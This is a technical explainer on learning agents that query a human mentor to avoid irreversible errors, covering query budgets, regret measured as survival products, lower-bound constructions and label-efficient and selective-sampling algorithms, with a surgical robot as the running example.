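# Query budgets and the cost of asking a human for help

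## How an agent asks for help, and how requests are counted

A learning agent is a program that acts repeatedly in an environment and adjusts its behaviour to what it observes. Most learn by trial and error, and most mathematical guarantees about them assume that no single error is too harmful. This assumption fails in tasks such as surgery, where one wrong action can cause irreparable damage. To avoid such errors, the agent can ask a trusted human or program what to do, an approach researchers have studied since the 1990s. This helper is the mentor (some papers write advisor, demonstrator or expert), and each request is a query.

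Answering queries takes human time. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) studies agents that have no mentor but may abstain from acting, on the grounds that a capable mentor can be costly or impractical at scale. A theory of asking for help therefore has to track both the harm the agent does and the number of queries it makes.

### What happens on one time step

Take a robot that operates on patients while a human surgeon supervises. A time step is one decision, say whether to cut a piece of tissue or leave it, and the situation is everything the robot's sensors report at that moment. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, divide each step into three parts:

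1. The environment presents a situation. The surgeon would take some particular action in it, which the robot cannot yet see.
2. The robot looks at the situation and decides whether to query.
3. If it queried, it sees the surgeon's action. It then chooses its own.

Other papers merge the last two parts. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives the agent one extra action, "delegate", which lets the advisor act for that step while the agent observes the action and its result. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2025) also treats the query as one more action, and the agent receives the payoff from the mentor's choice. Merging the parts doesn't change the number of queries counted. But a separate query decision also covers an agent that commits to its own action first and looks at the surgeon's answer only afterwards, to learn from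 it.

In this protocol, a query reveals one action, with no reasons and no estimate of how dangerous the alternatives were. Without a query, the robot learns nothing about the mentor. In the two papers by Plaut and his co-authors, it also can't learn from its own record of safe outcomes, because the agent never observes its payoffs. If the robot cuts and the patient is fine, the risk may have been one in a million or one in ten. An answer helps with later decisions only if the situations are related, so both papers assume that an action the mentor called safe in one situation is probably safe in a similar one.

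### Horizon, regret and traps

The horizon, T, is the number of time steps over which we judge the agent. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every situation, and regret is how much worse the agent does over those steps than some reference policy. Kosoy uses the best possible policy as the reference, while the papers by Plaut and his co-authors use the mentor's policy. In those papers, low regret means that the robot does nearly as well as its surgeon, which is a weak guarantee if the surgeon is careless.

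Regret is sublinear if it grows more slowly than the horizon T, so the average regret per step goes to zero as T increases. This is the usual goal in learning theory, and an agent can reach it while making any number of mistakes, as long as they become less frequent over time.

A catastrophe is an irreparable error. The corresponding idea for an agent that collects reward is a trap, a state from which it can never regain good long-run reward. Once the agent is in a trap, its regret grows in proportion to T. Kosoy's example has two states. In the first, action *a* earns a reward of 1 per step and keeps the agent there, while action *b* leads to the second state, where the reward is 0 forever. In another environment, *a* and *b* have swapped roles. An agent that does not know which environment it is in cannot safely try either action, and every algorithm has linear regret in at least one of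 the two. With a single query to an advisor who never enters traps, the agent can learn which action is safe.

Learning theory usually rules out traps by assumption. Some results assume that the environment has none, and others reset the agent to its starting point periodically. A third approach measures regret from the agent's current state, so a robot that has already killed the patient scores well if it acts as well as possible from then on. Kosoy observes that algorithms designed to achieve sublinear regret by this measure, for sufficiently general classes of environments, eventually enter every trap they encounter.

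### What the agent knows about its mentor

The agent starts with a policy class, the set of policies it considers possible for the mentor. Suppose the robot knows that the surgeon cuts tissue whenever its stiffness is below some threshold, but doesn't know the threshold. The class then contains one policy for each possible threshold.

Two numbers measure how hard such a class is to learn when there are two possible actions. The VC dimension (after Vapnik and Chervonenkis) is the largest number of situations for which every possible combination of actions matches some policy in the class. For thresholds it is 1, because a threshold can be set to cut or leave any single piece of tissue, but no threshold cuts the stiffer of two pieces and leaves the softer. The Littlestone dimension is the largest number of mistakes that an adversary can force on the best possible learner, when the learner sees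 the right answer after every guess and some policy in the class is always right. For thresholds it is infinite. The adversary keeps presenting a stiffness between the stiffest tissue known to be safe to cut and the softest known to be off limits, and declares each guess wrong. This can continue forever because there is always another stiffness between those two, and some threshold always fits the answers so far.

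This adversary relies on choosing each input exactly. With smooth inputs, it must instead draw each one from a distribution that gives no region more than a fixed multiple of its probability under some baseline, such as the uniform distribution, so it can no longer reliably hit an ever narrower gap. Finite VC dimension is then enough for sublinear regret, whereas the learner needs finite Littlestone dimension against an adversary that chooses inputs freely. Both results come from ordinary learning theory, where no mistake is irreparable and the learner sees the right answer on every step.

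### Survival is a product

If p₁ is the probability that the robot gets through the first step without catastrophe, p₂ is the probability that it gets through the second given that it survived the first, and so on, then by the chain rule of probability the chance of surviving all T steps is p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T. The steps don't have to be independent, because each factor is conditional on surviving the earlier steps. In the 2025 paper, Plaut and colleagues make this product the agent's objective.

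Small risks compound over a long horizon. Suppose the surgeon never causes a catastrophe and the robot adds a small risk on each of T = 10,000 steps. If the added risk is 1/√T, or 1% per step, the risks sum to 100. This regret is sublinear, because the average per step shrinks to zero as T grows, but the robot's chance of surviving is 0.99 to the power 10,000, or about 2 in 10⁴⁴. If the added risk is 1/T per step, the sum is 1 for any horizon, and the robot survives about 37% of the time. Survival becomes likely only when the per-step risk falls faster than 1/T. At 1/T^1.5, which is one in a million here, the sum is 0.01 and the robot survives with probability 99%.

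So safety needs subconstant regret, meaning that total regret goes to zero as the horizon T grows. Plaut and colleagues explain in the 2026 paper that the total shrinks as a function of T, not of the current step t. Within a single run, regret against a perfectly safe mentor can only accumulate. The designer sets the agent's caution according to T, so a robot built for a million decisions has to be more careful from its first cut than one built for ten thousand.

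Regret for a product appears in two forms. One could subtract the agent's chance of survival from the mentor's. The 2025 and 2026 papers instead subtract logarithms, with m₁, m₂ and so on for the mentor's chances:

regret = log(m₁ × m₂ × … × m_T) − log(p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T)

The 2025 paper defines regret as a difference of logarithms rather than a difference of products, and a footnote gives the reason. If the difference of logarithms goes to zero, the difference of products does too, but the reverse does not hold. For example, if a surgeon is safe 99.99% of the time on each step and a robot is safe 99.9% of the time, both are almost certain to cause a catastrophe over 100,000 steps. The difference of products is then about 0.00005, which looks like success, while the difference of logarithms is about 90. When the mentor is perfectly safe and the regret is small, the two forms nearly agree,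 and a regret of 0.01 means about a 1% chance of catastrophe. Because the logarithm of zero is undefined, the paper assumes that the mentor's chance of being safe on each step stays above some positive floor, and it counts the regret as infinite if the agent's chance is ever zero.

### Four ways to limit the asking

The simplest limit is a fixed budget of m queries for the robot. *Online Learning with LLM Experts from Limited Feedback* (2026) applies this kind of limit to an algorithm that chooses among several language models and can evaluate their responses in only m of T rounds. The algorithm's regret bound is √(T/m) times the bound with feedback on every round, so it is 10 times as large with feedback on 10,000 of a million rounds. When some models cost more to evaluate than others, the budget covers the total cost, and the algorithm waits longer between evaluations of the expensive models,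 in proportion to their price.

Most of the theorems about catastrophe limit the expected total instead, and require it to be sublinear in T. In the 2025 paper, this means that a single function of T, growing more slowly than T, bounds the expected number of queries for every mentor and every pattern of risk the assumptions allow. This is looser than a cap, because a single run can exceed the expected total. For example, the 2026 paper has a component that takes an expected query budget k and asks with probability k/T on each step, independently of everything else. With k = 1,000 and a million steps, about one run in six makes more than 1,030 queries. Kosoy uses a variant of this limit, which bounds the probability that the number of delegations over the agent's whole life exceeds any given figure.

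Query totals from different papers may not be comparable, because the papers may count over different units. *Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression* (2023) adds up the queries made at every step of T rounds, each with H steps. If a round is an operation with 500 decisions, 1,000 rounds could produce up to 500,000 queries.

A limit can also apply to the probability that an agent asks for help on a given step. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, prove that their agent's query probability tends to zero over time. The result is purely asymptotic, so it doesn't give a time step by which the probability will have fallen to any particular level.

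The last option is to assign each query a cost and add it to the cost of errors. *Minimizing Human Intervention in Online Classification* (Réveillard, Saketos and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent of this type, which labels a stream of items and, for each one, either calls a costly expert or guesses without feedback. This approach combines two objectives into one, but someone has to decide how to weigh queries against errors. For the robot, that would mean stating how many minutes of the surgeon's time are worth one severed artery. Plaut and colleagues treat regret and queries separately in the 2026 paper because, they write, it is unclear how to choose the trade-off.

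### How little a falling rate promises

Papers often describe a sublinear total number of queries by saying that the query rate goes to zero. If Q(T) is the expected number of queries over T steps, the average rate is Q(T)/T. The total is sublinear when Q(T) grows more slowly than T, which means that this ratio goes to zero.

However, a rate of asking that falls as the horizon T grows need not fall during any one run. For example, a robot could ask for help with probability k/T on every step, with k = √T. That probability is 1 in 1,000 throughout a run of a million steps, and 1 in 10,000 throughout a run of a hundred million. The rate goes to zero as T grows, but this rule alone doesn't make the robot ask less as it gains experience during a run.

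If the probability of asking on each step tends to zero, so does the average query rate, but the reverse isn't true. A robot that always asks on steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and only on those steps, makes 1,000 queries in a million steps. Its average rate tends to zero, but its probability of asking doesn't, because it is 1 at every perfect square.

Even when the probability of asking at each step falls to zero, the total number of requests depends almost entirely on how fast it falls. The table shows the totals for three schedules. Under the third, the agent always asks on the first two steps, where the formula gives no valid probability.

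| Probability of asking on step t | Expected queries in 1 million steps | Expected queries in 10 million steps | Probability on the millionth step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1/t | about 14 | about 17 | 0.0001% |
| 1/√t | about 2,000 | about 6,300 | 0.1% |
| 1/ln(t) | about 79,000 | about 665,000 | 7.2% |

If the surgeon needs one minute per answer, she spends about 15 minutes answering questions over the first million steps on the first schedule, 33 hours on the second and about 1,300 hours on the third. All three schedules satisfy the condition "the query probability tends to zero", but her total time grows without limit on each, though very slowly on the first.

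Some results are more specific about how fast the query probability falls. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021) bounds the expected sum of the cubes of the query probabilities. This rules out the 1/ln(t) schedule, whose cubes sum to infinity. It allows 1/√t, whose cubes sum to about 2.6. Because 1/√t itself sums to infinity, the bound allows an infinite number of queries.

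## Why too few requests make catastrophe almost certain

### No help at all

An agent without a mentor can find out what an action does only by taking it. In the 2026 paper, Plaut and colleagues use the "Heaven or Hell" problem to illustrate this difficulty. The agent starts in a state with two actions. One leads to high reward forever (Heaven) and the other to low reward forever (Hell), and the agent can't tell which is which. It can't ignore an untried action, because it may lead to Heaven, but it can't risk trying it either, because it may lead to Hell.

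Choosing at random doesn't help. In Kosoy's pair of environments, the safe action and the ruinous one swap roles. If the agent begins with action *a* with probability p, it falls into the trap on its first step with probability 1 − p in one environment and p in the other. Its expected regret over T steps is at least about (1 − p)T in the first and pT in the second. These add up to T, so at least one of them is T/2 or more. Over a million steps, an agent that tosses a fair coin loses about 500,000 units of reward on average in each environment, and with any other value of p it loses more in one of them.

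Unless we assume that every error is recoverable, an agent has two ways to avoid catastrophe. It can start with prior knowledge, such as a policy it knows to be safe, or it can get outside help.

### Exploring until something breaks

In these examples, a single choice decides the outcome. In a richer world, dangers recur, and an agent could avoid whatever looks suspicious. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) examines the case where the agent must also become optimal.

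An agent is asymptotically optimal if its expected future reward approaches the best achievable from its current position, in every environment whose probabilities a computer program could calculate. The strong version requires the gap between the two to shrink to zero, while the weak version requires only that the gap's average over time does. Both standards are modest, because even an agent in a trap can meet them by doing as well as is possible from there.

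The theorem's one assumption about the true environment, called No Heaven, is that no course of action brings near-maximal reward forever. Under this assumption, for any event and any strongly asymptotically optimal agent, with probability 1 either the event will happen or the agent will permanently lose access to it. If the event is the agent's own destruction, Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, reasoning that an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose a great deal of capacity before it became unable to destroy itself.

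The proof shows that such an agent has to try everything, over and over:

1. Suppose a certain opportunity keeps recurring, and the agent takes it nine times and then never again.
2. Imagine a second environment that behaves exactly like the real one until the tenth attempt, and then pays maximal reward forever. A program could calculate its probabilities too, so the agent must also become optimal there.
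3. The agent never makes the tenth attempt, so its experience is the same in both environments. In the second, it forever passes up a maximal reward that is one attempt away. Its expected reward stays short of the optimum, which contradicts the assumption that it is asymptotically optimal.

The same argument works for any number of attempts, so the agent takes the opportunity infinitely often. If each attempt destroys the agent with probability at least ε, its chance of surviving n attempts is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which goes to zero as n grows. At a risk of one in a thousand per attempt, about 5 agents in 100,000 survive 10,000 attempts. The same result holds for weakly optimal agents when the opportunity arises on a positive fraction of time steps.

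I would not read too much into the word "incapacitated". Cohen and colleagues concede that destruction could become inaccessible for esoteric reasons that don't amount to incapacity.

 The theorem also gives no date: it says what happens eventually, and only if the danger keeps coming back.

An agent can escape this fate by giving up on optimality. In one of the paper's examples, the first action always pays 1/2, while the second either pays nothing until some unknown time and 1 from then on, or never pays. A Bayesian agent initially gives "never" a probability of 1/2. If it tries the second action at step 100 and gets nothing, its estimate of the chance that the action will ever pay drops to 1 in 103, and another attempt isn't worth the lost reward. The agent stops exploring, and if the action starts to pay at step 200, it never finds out. Cohen and colleagues' remedy is an agent that leaves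 the exploring to a mentor and whose request probability fades to zero.

### With a mentor, but too few queries

A mentor lets the agent learn about an action without trying it. Theorem 4.1 of the 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues shows that if the expected number of queries is sublinear in the horizon T, worst-case regret grows without limit as T increases, even when the mentor never causes a catastrophe. Regret here is the logarithm of the mentor's chance of survival minus the logarithm of the agent's, so the agent's chance of survival goes to zero in this worst case. Measured as a plain difference between the two chances, regret tends to 1, its maximum.

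The proof constructs a problem on which any such agent fails. Suppose that on every step, the surgical robot's sensors measure the stiffness of a piece of tissue as a number drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1. The robot can either cut the tissue or leave it.

1. Divide the range of stiffness into f equal sections, and toss a fair coin for each to decide whether cutting or leaving is safe there. The surgeon knows the results. Because the tosses are independent, her answer in one section reveals nothing about the others.
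2. Give the safe action no risk. Give the wrong action a risk of L times the distance to the nearest edge of the section, which is zero at the edges, L/(2f) in the middle and L/(4f) on average. L is the constant in the local generalization assumption: copying the surgeon's action from a situation at distance δ changes the risk by at most L × δ. The construction obeys this rule, because any tissue that she would treat differently lies beyond an edge, and so at least as far away as the edge.
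3. Let Q be the number of queries. They reach at most Q sections, so if f is much larger than Q, most sections never contain a query.
4. In those sections the robot has to guess. It never observes its payoffs, so its choice is independent of the coin toss, and it is wrong about half the time.
5. Over the whole run, the robot makes about T/2 wrong choices with an average risk of L/(4f) each. The risks add up to LT/(8f), and the chance of survival is about e^(−LT/(8f)).
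6. Set f = √(QT). The exponent becomes (L/8) × √(T/Q). If Q is sublinear, T/Q grows without limit, and survival goes to zero.
7. So far this is an average over all the coin tosses. At least one particular sequence of tosses must be as bad as the average, and that sequence gives the worst case.

The harm comes from many small risks adding up. With L = 1 and 31,600 sections, each wrong choice has about a 1 in 126,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, and the robot makes half a million wrong choices.

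### How many sections, and how many queries

The number of sections, f, has to be larger than the number of queries and smaller than the horizon, T. If there are no more sections than queries, the robot can ask once in each section and learn the surgeon's whole rule. If f = T, wrong actions are too safe to make catastrophe almost certain. Even a robot that chose the wrong action on every step would survive with probability about e^(−L/4). For L = 1, that is 78%, and a robot that guessed would survive about 88% of the time.

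With L = 1, a million steps and 1,000 queries, the square-root rule gives about 31,600 sections and an exponent of 3.95, so the robot has about a 2% chance of surviving. With 100 million steps and 10,000 queries, there are a million sections and the exponent is 12.5, so the chance of survival falls to about 4 in a million. The robot asks ten times as many questions in the longer run, but it makes a hundred times as many decisions. These figures are calculated from the construction using the paper's rough estimate of the exponent. The formal proof establishes an exponent only 1/32 as large, partly because it counts only inputs near the middle of each section. That bound alone allows survival probabilities of up to about 90% in the shorter run and 68% in the longer one.

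The square root makes the proof simple, but f = 2Q does the most damage. That value maximizes the exponent, which is LT(f − Q)/(8f²) if we allow for the sections in which the robot has an answer. The table applies this formula to a million steps, 1,000 queries and L = 1.

| Sections | Share of sections with an answer | Average risk of a wrong action | Chance of survival |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
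| 1,000 | 100% | 1 in 4,000 | about 100% |
| 2,000 | 50% | 1 in 8,000 | below 1 in 10 trillion |
| 31,600 | 3% | 1 in 126,000 | about 2% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 1 in 4 million | about 88% |

With 2,000 sections, the paper's key lemma limits the chance of survival to about 14%, even with its cautious constants. By the same formula, a robot facing this family of problems has to query on roughly one step in 22, or about 45,000 times in a million steps, to have an even chance of surviving the worst choice of f. The number of queries needed doubles if the horizon doubles.

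### What the construction assumes

This is a worst-case result. For every agent that asks sparingly and every long horizon, there is a problem on which the agent almost certainly fails, but real surgery need not resemble that problem. The surgeon's rule in the construction switches between cutting and leaving thousands of times, with no pattern. Every combination of actions across the f sections is a possible rule, so the policy class has VC dimension f, which increases without limit as the horizon grows. The theorem doesn't apply to a surgeon who cuts everything below a single stiffness threshold, because her policy comes from a class of VC dimension 1. An algorithm that asks only in unfamiliar situations relies on this exception.

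The construction is otherwise easy for the agent, since the inputs are uniformly random, the risks stay the same throughout, and the mentor is perfect. So if the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complicated, smooth inputs are not enough to protect an agent that asks for help too rarely.

### A simple mentor is not enough either

In an appendix to the 2025 paper, Plaut and colleagues prove that a simple policy class does not remove the need for local generalization, even when inputs are smooth.

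Suppose the surgeon cuts tissue only if its stiffness falls within one interval. The class of such rules has VC dimension 2, since an interval can include or exclude each of two points, but it can't include the outer two of three points without the middle one. Stiffness is again uniformly random. Without local generalization, the risk can jump from one extreme to the other, so let the surgeon's action always be safe and any other action always be fatal.

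The range is again divided into f sections, and one is picked at random as the interval where she cuts. With Q queries, the robot finds that interval with probability at most Q/f. If it doesn't find it and leaves all the tissue in the sections it hasn't asked about, the first piece from the hidden section kills the patient. If it cuts in any of those sections, the patient dies unless it happens to pick the right one. With a million steps, 1,000 queries and 31,600 sections, the robot finds the interval about 3% of the time. The hidden section comes up about 32 times on average, so the robot can't count on avoiding it, and the patient's chance of survival is also about 3%.

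Local generalization limits the risk from these mistakes. The hidden section is so narrow that every piece in it is within 1/63,000 of tissue the surgeon would leave. With L = 1, wrongly leaving a piece adds a risk of at most 1 in 63,000, and all 32 mistakes together add at most about 1 in 2,000.

Whether the assumption holds depends on how the inputs represent the situation. Plaut and colleagues use the example of spots on an X-ray. If the danger rises abruptly above 3 mm, then spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm are close in size but carry very different risks, and encoding size as a single dimension may violate the assumption.

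### The open case

The positive results cover policy classes of finite VC dimension when inputs are smooth, and classes of finite Littlestone dimension when an adversary picks the inputs. The 2025 paper leaves open the case of finite VC dimension and fully adversarial inputs.

A learner of thresholds can avoid catastrophe, although ordinary learning theory suggests otherwise because an adversary can force endless mistakes. Another appendix gives an algorithm with subconstant regret and sublinear queries for any one-dimensional inputs, provided that the mentor's policy switches action only a bounded number of times. The adversary can still force mistakes by working in an ever narrower gap, but under local generalization a mistake in a narrow gap does very little harm. Whether something similar works for every class of finite VC dimension is unresolved, and the 2026 paper by Plaut and colleagues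 relies on the same two pairs of assumptions as before.

*Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (2026) studies a related problem in which the learner may abstain from predicting. For any class of VC dimension d, it bounds misclassification and abstention errors over T steps by d² × T^(3/4), up to logarithmic factors, when the adversary fixes its inputs in advance. Against an adversary that reacts to the learner, its guarantees require a further structural condition on the class, and the general case is open there too. A positive answer wouldn't by itself settle the question about catastrophe. For d = 1 and a million steps, T^(3/4) is about 31,600 errors, so an agent that must avoid even one fatal error would also need a limit on the harm each error can do.

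## What randomly timed requests buy: the trade-off between errors and queries

Suppose for now that no single error is fatal and only the number of errors matters. An agent can then tolerate being wrong on some of the steps where it doesn't ask, as long as the answers it gets make such errors rare. The simplest way to use k queries over T steps is to ask with probability p = k/T on every step, regardless of the situation.

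### Learning from a sample of answers

Learning theorists call this problem label-efficient prediction. In each round, a forecaster guesses the next item in a sequence and sees the true value only if it uses a query. For the surgical robot, the item is the surgeon's decision to cut or leave, and the robot bases its guesses on N candidate policies. Its regret is the number of errors it makes beyond those of the best candidate. Helmbold and Panizza proposed the problem, and Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and Stoltz (2005), in *Minimizing regret with label efficient prediction*, worked out how the achievable regret depends on the number of queries.

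If the robot saw every answer, it could count each candidate's errors and favour the candidates with the fewest. With only a sample of answers, it has to estimate the counts:

1. On each step, the robot asks with probability p, independently of everything else.
2. If it asks, it adds 1/p errors, rather than one, to the total of every candidate that got this step wrong.
3. If it doesn't ask, it adds nothing.

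An error therefore adds p × 1/p = 1 to a candidate's total on average, so the estimate is unbiased. If a candidate disagrees with the surgeon on 3,000 of a million decisions and the robot asks 1% of the time, the robot catches about 30 of the disagreements and counts each as 100, which gives about 3,000. The estimate is typically off by about 500, because the number caught varies by five or six.

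The coin that decides whether the robot asks for help has to have the same odds in every situation. If the robot asked mostly about soft tissue, a candidate that errs on hard tissue would look better than it is. If it asked on a fixed schedule, such as every hundredth step, an adversary could put the difficult cases between requests.

Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues proved matching upper and lower bounds on the regret for a fixed number of queries. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi explain in *Prediction, Learning, and Games* (2006) that with m queries, the regret per round is of order √(ln N/m), compared with √(ln N/T) for a forecaster that sees every answer. So m answers spread over a long run give about the same accuracy per round as m rounds with full information. Over all T rounds, the regret is of order T√(ln N/m).

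For 1,000 candidates, a million steps and 10,000 queries, this formula gives about 26,000 extra errors. The textbook also gives a version with explicit constants, which limits the regret on the steps without a query to 8T√(ln(4N/δ)/m). This version holds with any chosen probability 1 − δ, and at 95% confidence the limit is about 269,000. The formulas are much more useful for showing how errors scale with queries than for predicting a particular number of errors.

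The square root arises because two mediocre candidates are hard to tell apart. Suppose they disagree on half of all steps and their error rates differ by half a percentage point. With 10,000 random answers, the robot picks the worse one about a quarter of the time, and it then makes 5,000 more errors over a million steps. Detecting a gap half as large with the same reliability takes four times as many answers.

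Very few queries are enough if the only aim is for the average regret to vanish eventually. An earlier version of the paper, *Minimizing Regret with Label Efficient Prediction* (2004), gives a sufficient query rate of order (ln T)(ln ln T)²/T. Ignoring constants, that is about 95 queries in a million steps, or 156 in a hundred million. But with 1,000 candidates, 95 answers leave an average regret of about 0.27 per step, so the guarantee is still weak after a million steps.

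### Turning any learner into one that asks occasionally

The 2005 result applies to one algorithm. In the 2026 paper, Plaut and colleagues extend the idea to any algorithm designed to see an answer on every step. Their agent runs the algorithm but lets it remember only the steps on which the agent asked. Suppose the algorithm's regret over T steps with full feedback is at most R(T), where R is concave, meaning that each extra step adds no more to it than the step before. By Theorem 1, an agent that asks with probability k/T has regret of at most (T/k) × R(k).

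The proof takes four steps:

1. Toss the coins for all T steps before the run starts. This changes nothing, because the coins don't depend on anything that happens. Let K be the number of steps on which the coin tells the agent to ask. On average, K equals k.
2. On those K steps, the algorithm sees every answer, so it faces an ordinary problem of length K and its regret there is at most R(K). Most of the formal proof goes into this step, because an adversary may also react to what the agent does between queries.
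3. K varies from run to run, but because R is concave, the average of R(K) is at most R(k).
4. The agent chooses each action without looking at that step's coin, so the K steps are a fair sample of its behaviour. Regret on the sample is on average a fraction k/T of total regret, which makes the total at most (T/k) × R(k).

The 1/p weights from label-efficient prediction reappear in the last step as the factor T/k. For an algorithm with R(k) = √k, the theorem gives T/√k, the same rate as before.

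The rate improves if the mentor's policy is one of the candidates, because then one candidate never errs. A single answer that contradicts a candidate eliminates it, so a candidate that errs on 1% of steps is eliminated after about 100 queries on average. With full feedback, regret on smooth inputs can then be kept to order d log T + 1/σ for a class of VC dimension d, where 1/σ is the largest factor by which the adversary can raise the probability of any region above the baseline. For a class of Littlestone dimension d, the bound is d. With random queries, these bounds become (T/k)(d log k + 1/σ) and (T/k)d.

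Suppose the robot knows that the surgeon cuts whenever a weighted sum of nine sensor readings falls below some cut-off, but doesn't know the weights or the cut-off. Such rules have VC dimension 10. If we ignore constants and the 1/σ term, the robot makes about 9,000 mistakes in a million steps with 10,000 queries, and about 1,150 with 100,000 queries. Ten times as many queries reduce the mistakes by a factor of about eight rather than ten, because the logarithm grows slightly. Almost all of these mistakes happen while nobody is checking. If each mistake had a one in 10,000 chance of being fatal, the patient would have about a 59% chance of dying from 9,000 mistakes.

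### One factor of 1/p or two

In 2025, Plaut and colleagues used a weaker bound on the number of mistakes, 2 ln N/p² for N candidate policies. If the robot asks 1% of the time (p = 0.01), the factor 1/p² is 10,000, while the corresponding factor in the 2026 bound is 100.

The weaker bound comes from *Online Learning with Sublinear Best-Action Queries* (Russo, Celli and colleagues, 2024), which studies a somewhat different problem. Its example is a platform that decides whether to flag posts as harmful and can send at most k of them to human reviewers. A query reveals the best action for the current step before the agent acts, and the agent takes that action. Regret is measured against the best fixed action, which may be wrong on many steps.

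Russo and colleagues use Hedge, an algorithm that keeps a weight for each option and picks options with probabilities proportional to the weights. After an answer, it multiplies each weight by e^(−η × estimated loss), so options that did badly lose weight, and a larger learning rate η makes them lose it faster. Two terms make up the regret:

- Slow learning costs (ln N)/η.
- Noise in the estimates costs about η/p times the gap between the best fixed option's total loss and the loss from taking the best action on every step.

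The queries also recover a fraction p of that gap, because on that fraction of the steps the agent takes the best action, which the fixed option may miss. With η = p², this saving cancels the noise, leaving (ln N)/p².

This beats ordinary label-efficient prediction only if the agent asks often enough. Up to logarithmic factors, the bound is the smaller of T/√k and T²/k². The second is smaller once k exceeds T^(2/3), which is 10,000 queries in a million steps. Russo and colleagues also prove that no algorithm has a better rate for losses in general.

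The 2026 bound is better because it assumes that one candidate always agrees with the mentor. That candidate has no losses, so the gap is zero and the learning rate doesn't need to be as low as p². With η = p/2 and a candidate that never errs, Russo and colleagues' lemma about Hedge gives at most 4 ln N/p mistakes. The 2025 paper also assumes that the mentor's policy is in the class, but its mistake bound doesn't use this assumption to remove the extra factor.

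The table compares the rates for a million steps. It uses 10 ln k in place of ln N throughout, to match the example with nine sensors, and omits other constants.

| Queries | No perfect candidate, answers used only for learning | No perfect candidate, agent also acts on the answers (1/p²) | One perfect candidate (1/p) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 263,000 | no useful bound | 69,000 |
| 10,000 | 96,000 | 921,000 | 9,200 |
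| 100,000 | 34,000 | 11,500 | 1,150 |

Changing the size of the class moves the crossover from 10,000 queries to nearly 50,000. The last column assumes that some candidate is perfect, which the robot can't easily check. If the surgeon also reacts to something the sensors don't measure, no candidate is perfect, and one of the other two columns applies instead.

Best-action queries help even when the agent sees the outcome of every step without asking. Without queries, regret is of order √T, or about 1,000 over a million steps. With k queries, it is of order T/k once k exceeds √T, so 10,000 queries reduce it to about 100. In this setting the estimates need no reweighting, so the noise is only η times the gap, and with a learning rate of η = p the reduction in regret from queries cancels the noise.

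### Putting a price on a query

None of these bounds says how many queries to buy. For that, the designer has to set a price c, the number of mistakes that would be as bad as one more query. With a perfect candidate, the total cost over the run is

(T/k)A + ck

where A stands for the difficulty of the class, such as d ln k. If we treat A as a constant, one more query prevents about TA/k² mistakes. It pays to keep buying until this falls to c, which happens at k = √(TA/c). At that point the agent's mistakes cost exactly as much as its queries, and the total is 2√(cTA).

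For a million steps and A = 92, the value at 10,000 queries in the example, the formula gives:

| Price of one query, in mistakes | Best number of queries | Mistakes | Total cost, in mistakes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 3,000 | 30,000 | 61,000 |
| 1 | 9,600 | 9,600 | 19,000 |
| 0.1 | 30,000 | 3,000 | 6,100 |
| 0.01 | 96,000 | 960 | 1,900 |

If the price of a query quadruples, the best budget halves. If the horizon quadruples, the best budget doubles, so the agent asks half as often per step. The formula stops applying at extreme prices. When a query costs less than about 1/11,000 of a mistake, the agent should ask on every step. When it costs more than about 2,700 mistakes, the total exceeds a million, and an agent that never asked could not do worse.

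Without a perfect candidate, the combined loss from mistakes and queries is T√(A/k) + ck, and the best budget is k = (T√A/(2c))^(2/3). If a query counts as much as a mistake (c = 1), the best budget is about 28,000 queries, and the agent makes 57,000 mistakes. That is three times as many queries as in the perfect case and six times as many mistakes. *Prediction, Learning, and Games* describes the same trade-off in a game where one action reveals the outcome but may add up to one unit of loss each time. The best number of revealing actions and the regret are both of order T^(2/3) in that game too.

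Plaut and colleagues' 2026 paper keeps queries and regret separate because it is unclear how to choose the trade-off between them. This is less of a problem when all mistakes are equally serious. With a perfect candidate, a designer who misjudges the exchange rate between mistakes and queries by a factor of four ends up with a weighted total only 25% above the minimum. Misjudging it by a factor of 100 makes the total about five times the minimum. But a surgical robot's mistakes range from harmless to fatal, and the formula allows only one exchange rate.

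The formulas assume that each payment reveals the mentor's action, which tells the agent how every candidate would have done. An agent that pays to see the reward for its own action takes the risk first and may learn little about the alternatives. An agent that pays to abstain avoids the risk on that step, but it learns nothing unless someone tells it the right answer. Neither price can simply replace c in the formulas.

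### Asking when the answer is close

A robot that asks at random times uses most of its budget on questions it could already answer. After a few thousand answers, it may be sure about nearly all tissue, but it keeps asking about that tissue as often as before. In selective sampling, the agent asks only when its prediction is close to a tie.

*Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression* analyses an algorithm of this kind called SAGE. The expert's answers are noisy, so the surgeon might choose to cut a given piece of tissue 60% of the time and to leave it 40% of the time. The difference, 0.2, is the margin. The agent's goal is to match the answer she favours. When there are two actions, each step goes as follows:

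1. The agent fits a model to the answers so far and uses it to estimate which action she favours and by what margin.
2. It considers every model in its class that stays close to its own past predictions on the steps where it asked. The largest difference between such a model and its current estimate is its uncertainty about this situation.
3. If the estimated margin is larger than the uncertainty, all these models favour the same action, and the agent takes it without asking. Otherwise it asks.

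With high probability, the true model is always among those the agent is considering. So when the agent doesn't ask, it takes the action the surgeon favours. Any errors then occur on steps where it asks, because it commits to an action before it sees the answer. With random asking, nearly all errors instead occur on steps where it doesn't ask.

For any margin ε, and up to logarithmic factors, the bounds are:

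regret ≤ εT_ε + R/ε

queries ≤ T_ε + R × E/ε²

T_ε is the number of steps on which the surgeon's margin is ε or less. R is the regret of the method that fits the model. E is the eluder dimension, the length of the longest sequence of situations such that, at each one, some model that nearly matched the truth on all the earlier situations is wrong by more than ε. For linear models with d parameters, R is about d ln T and E is of order d.

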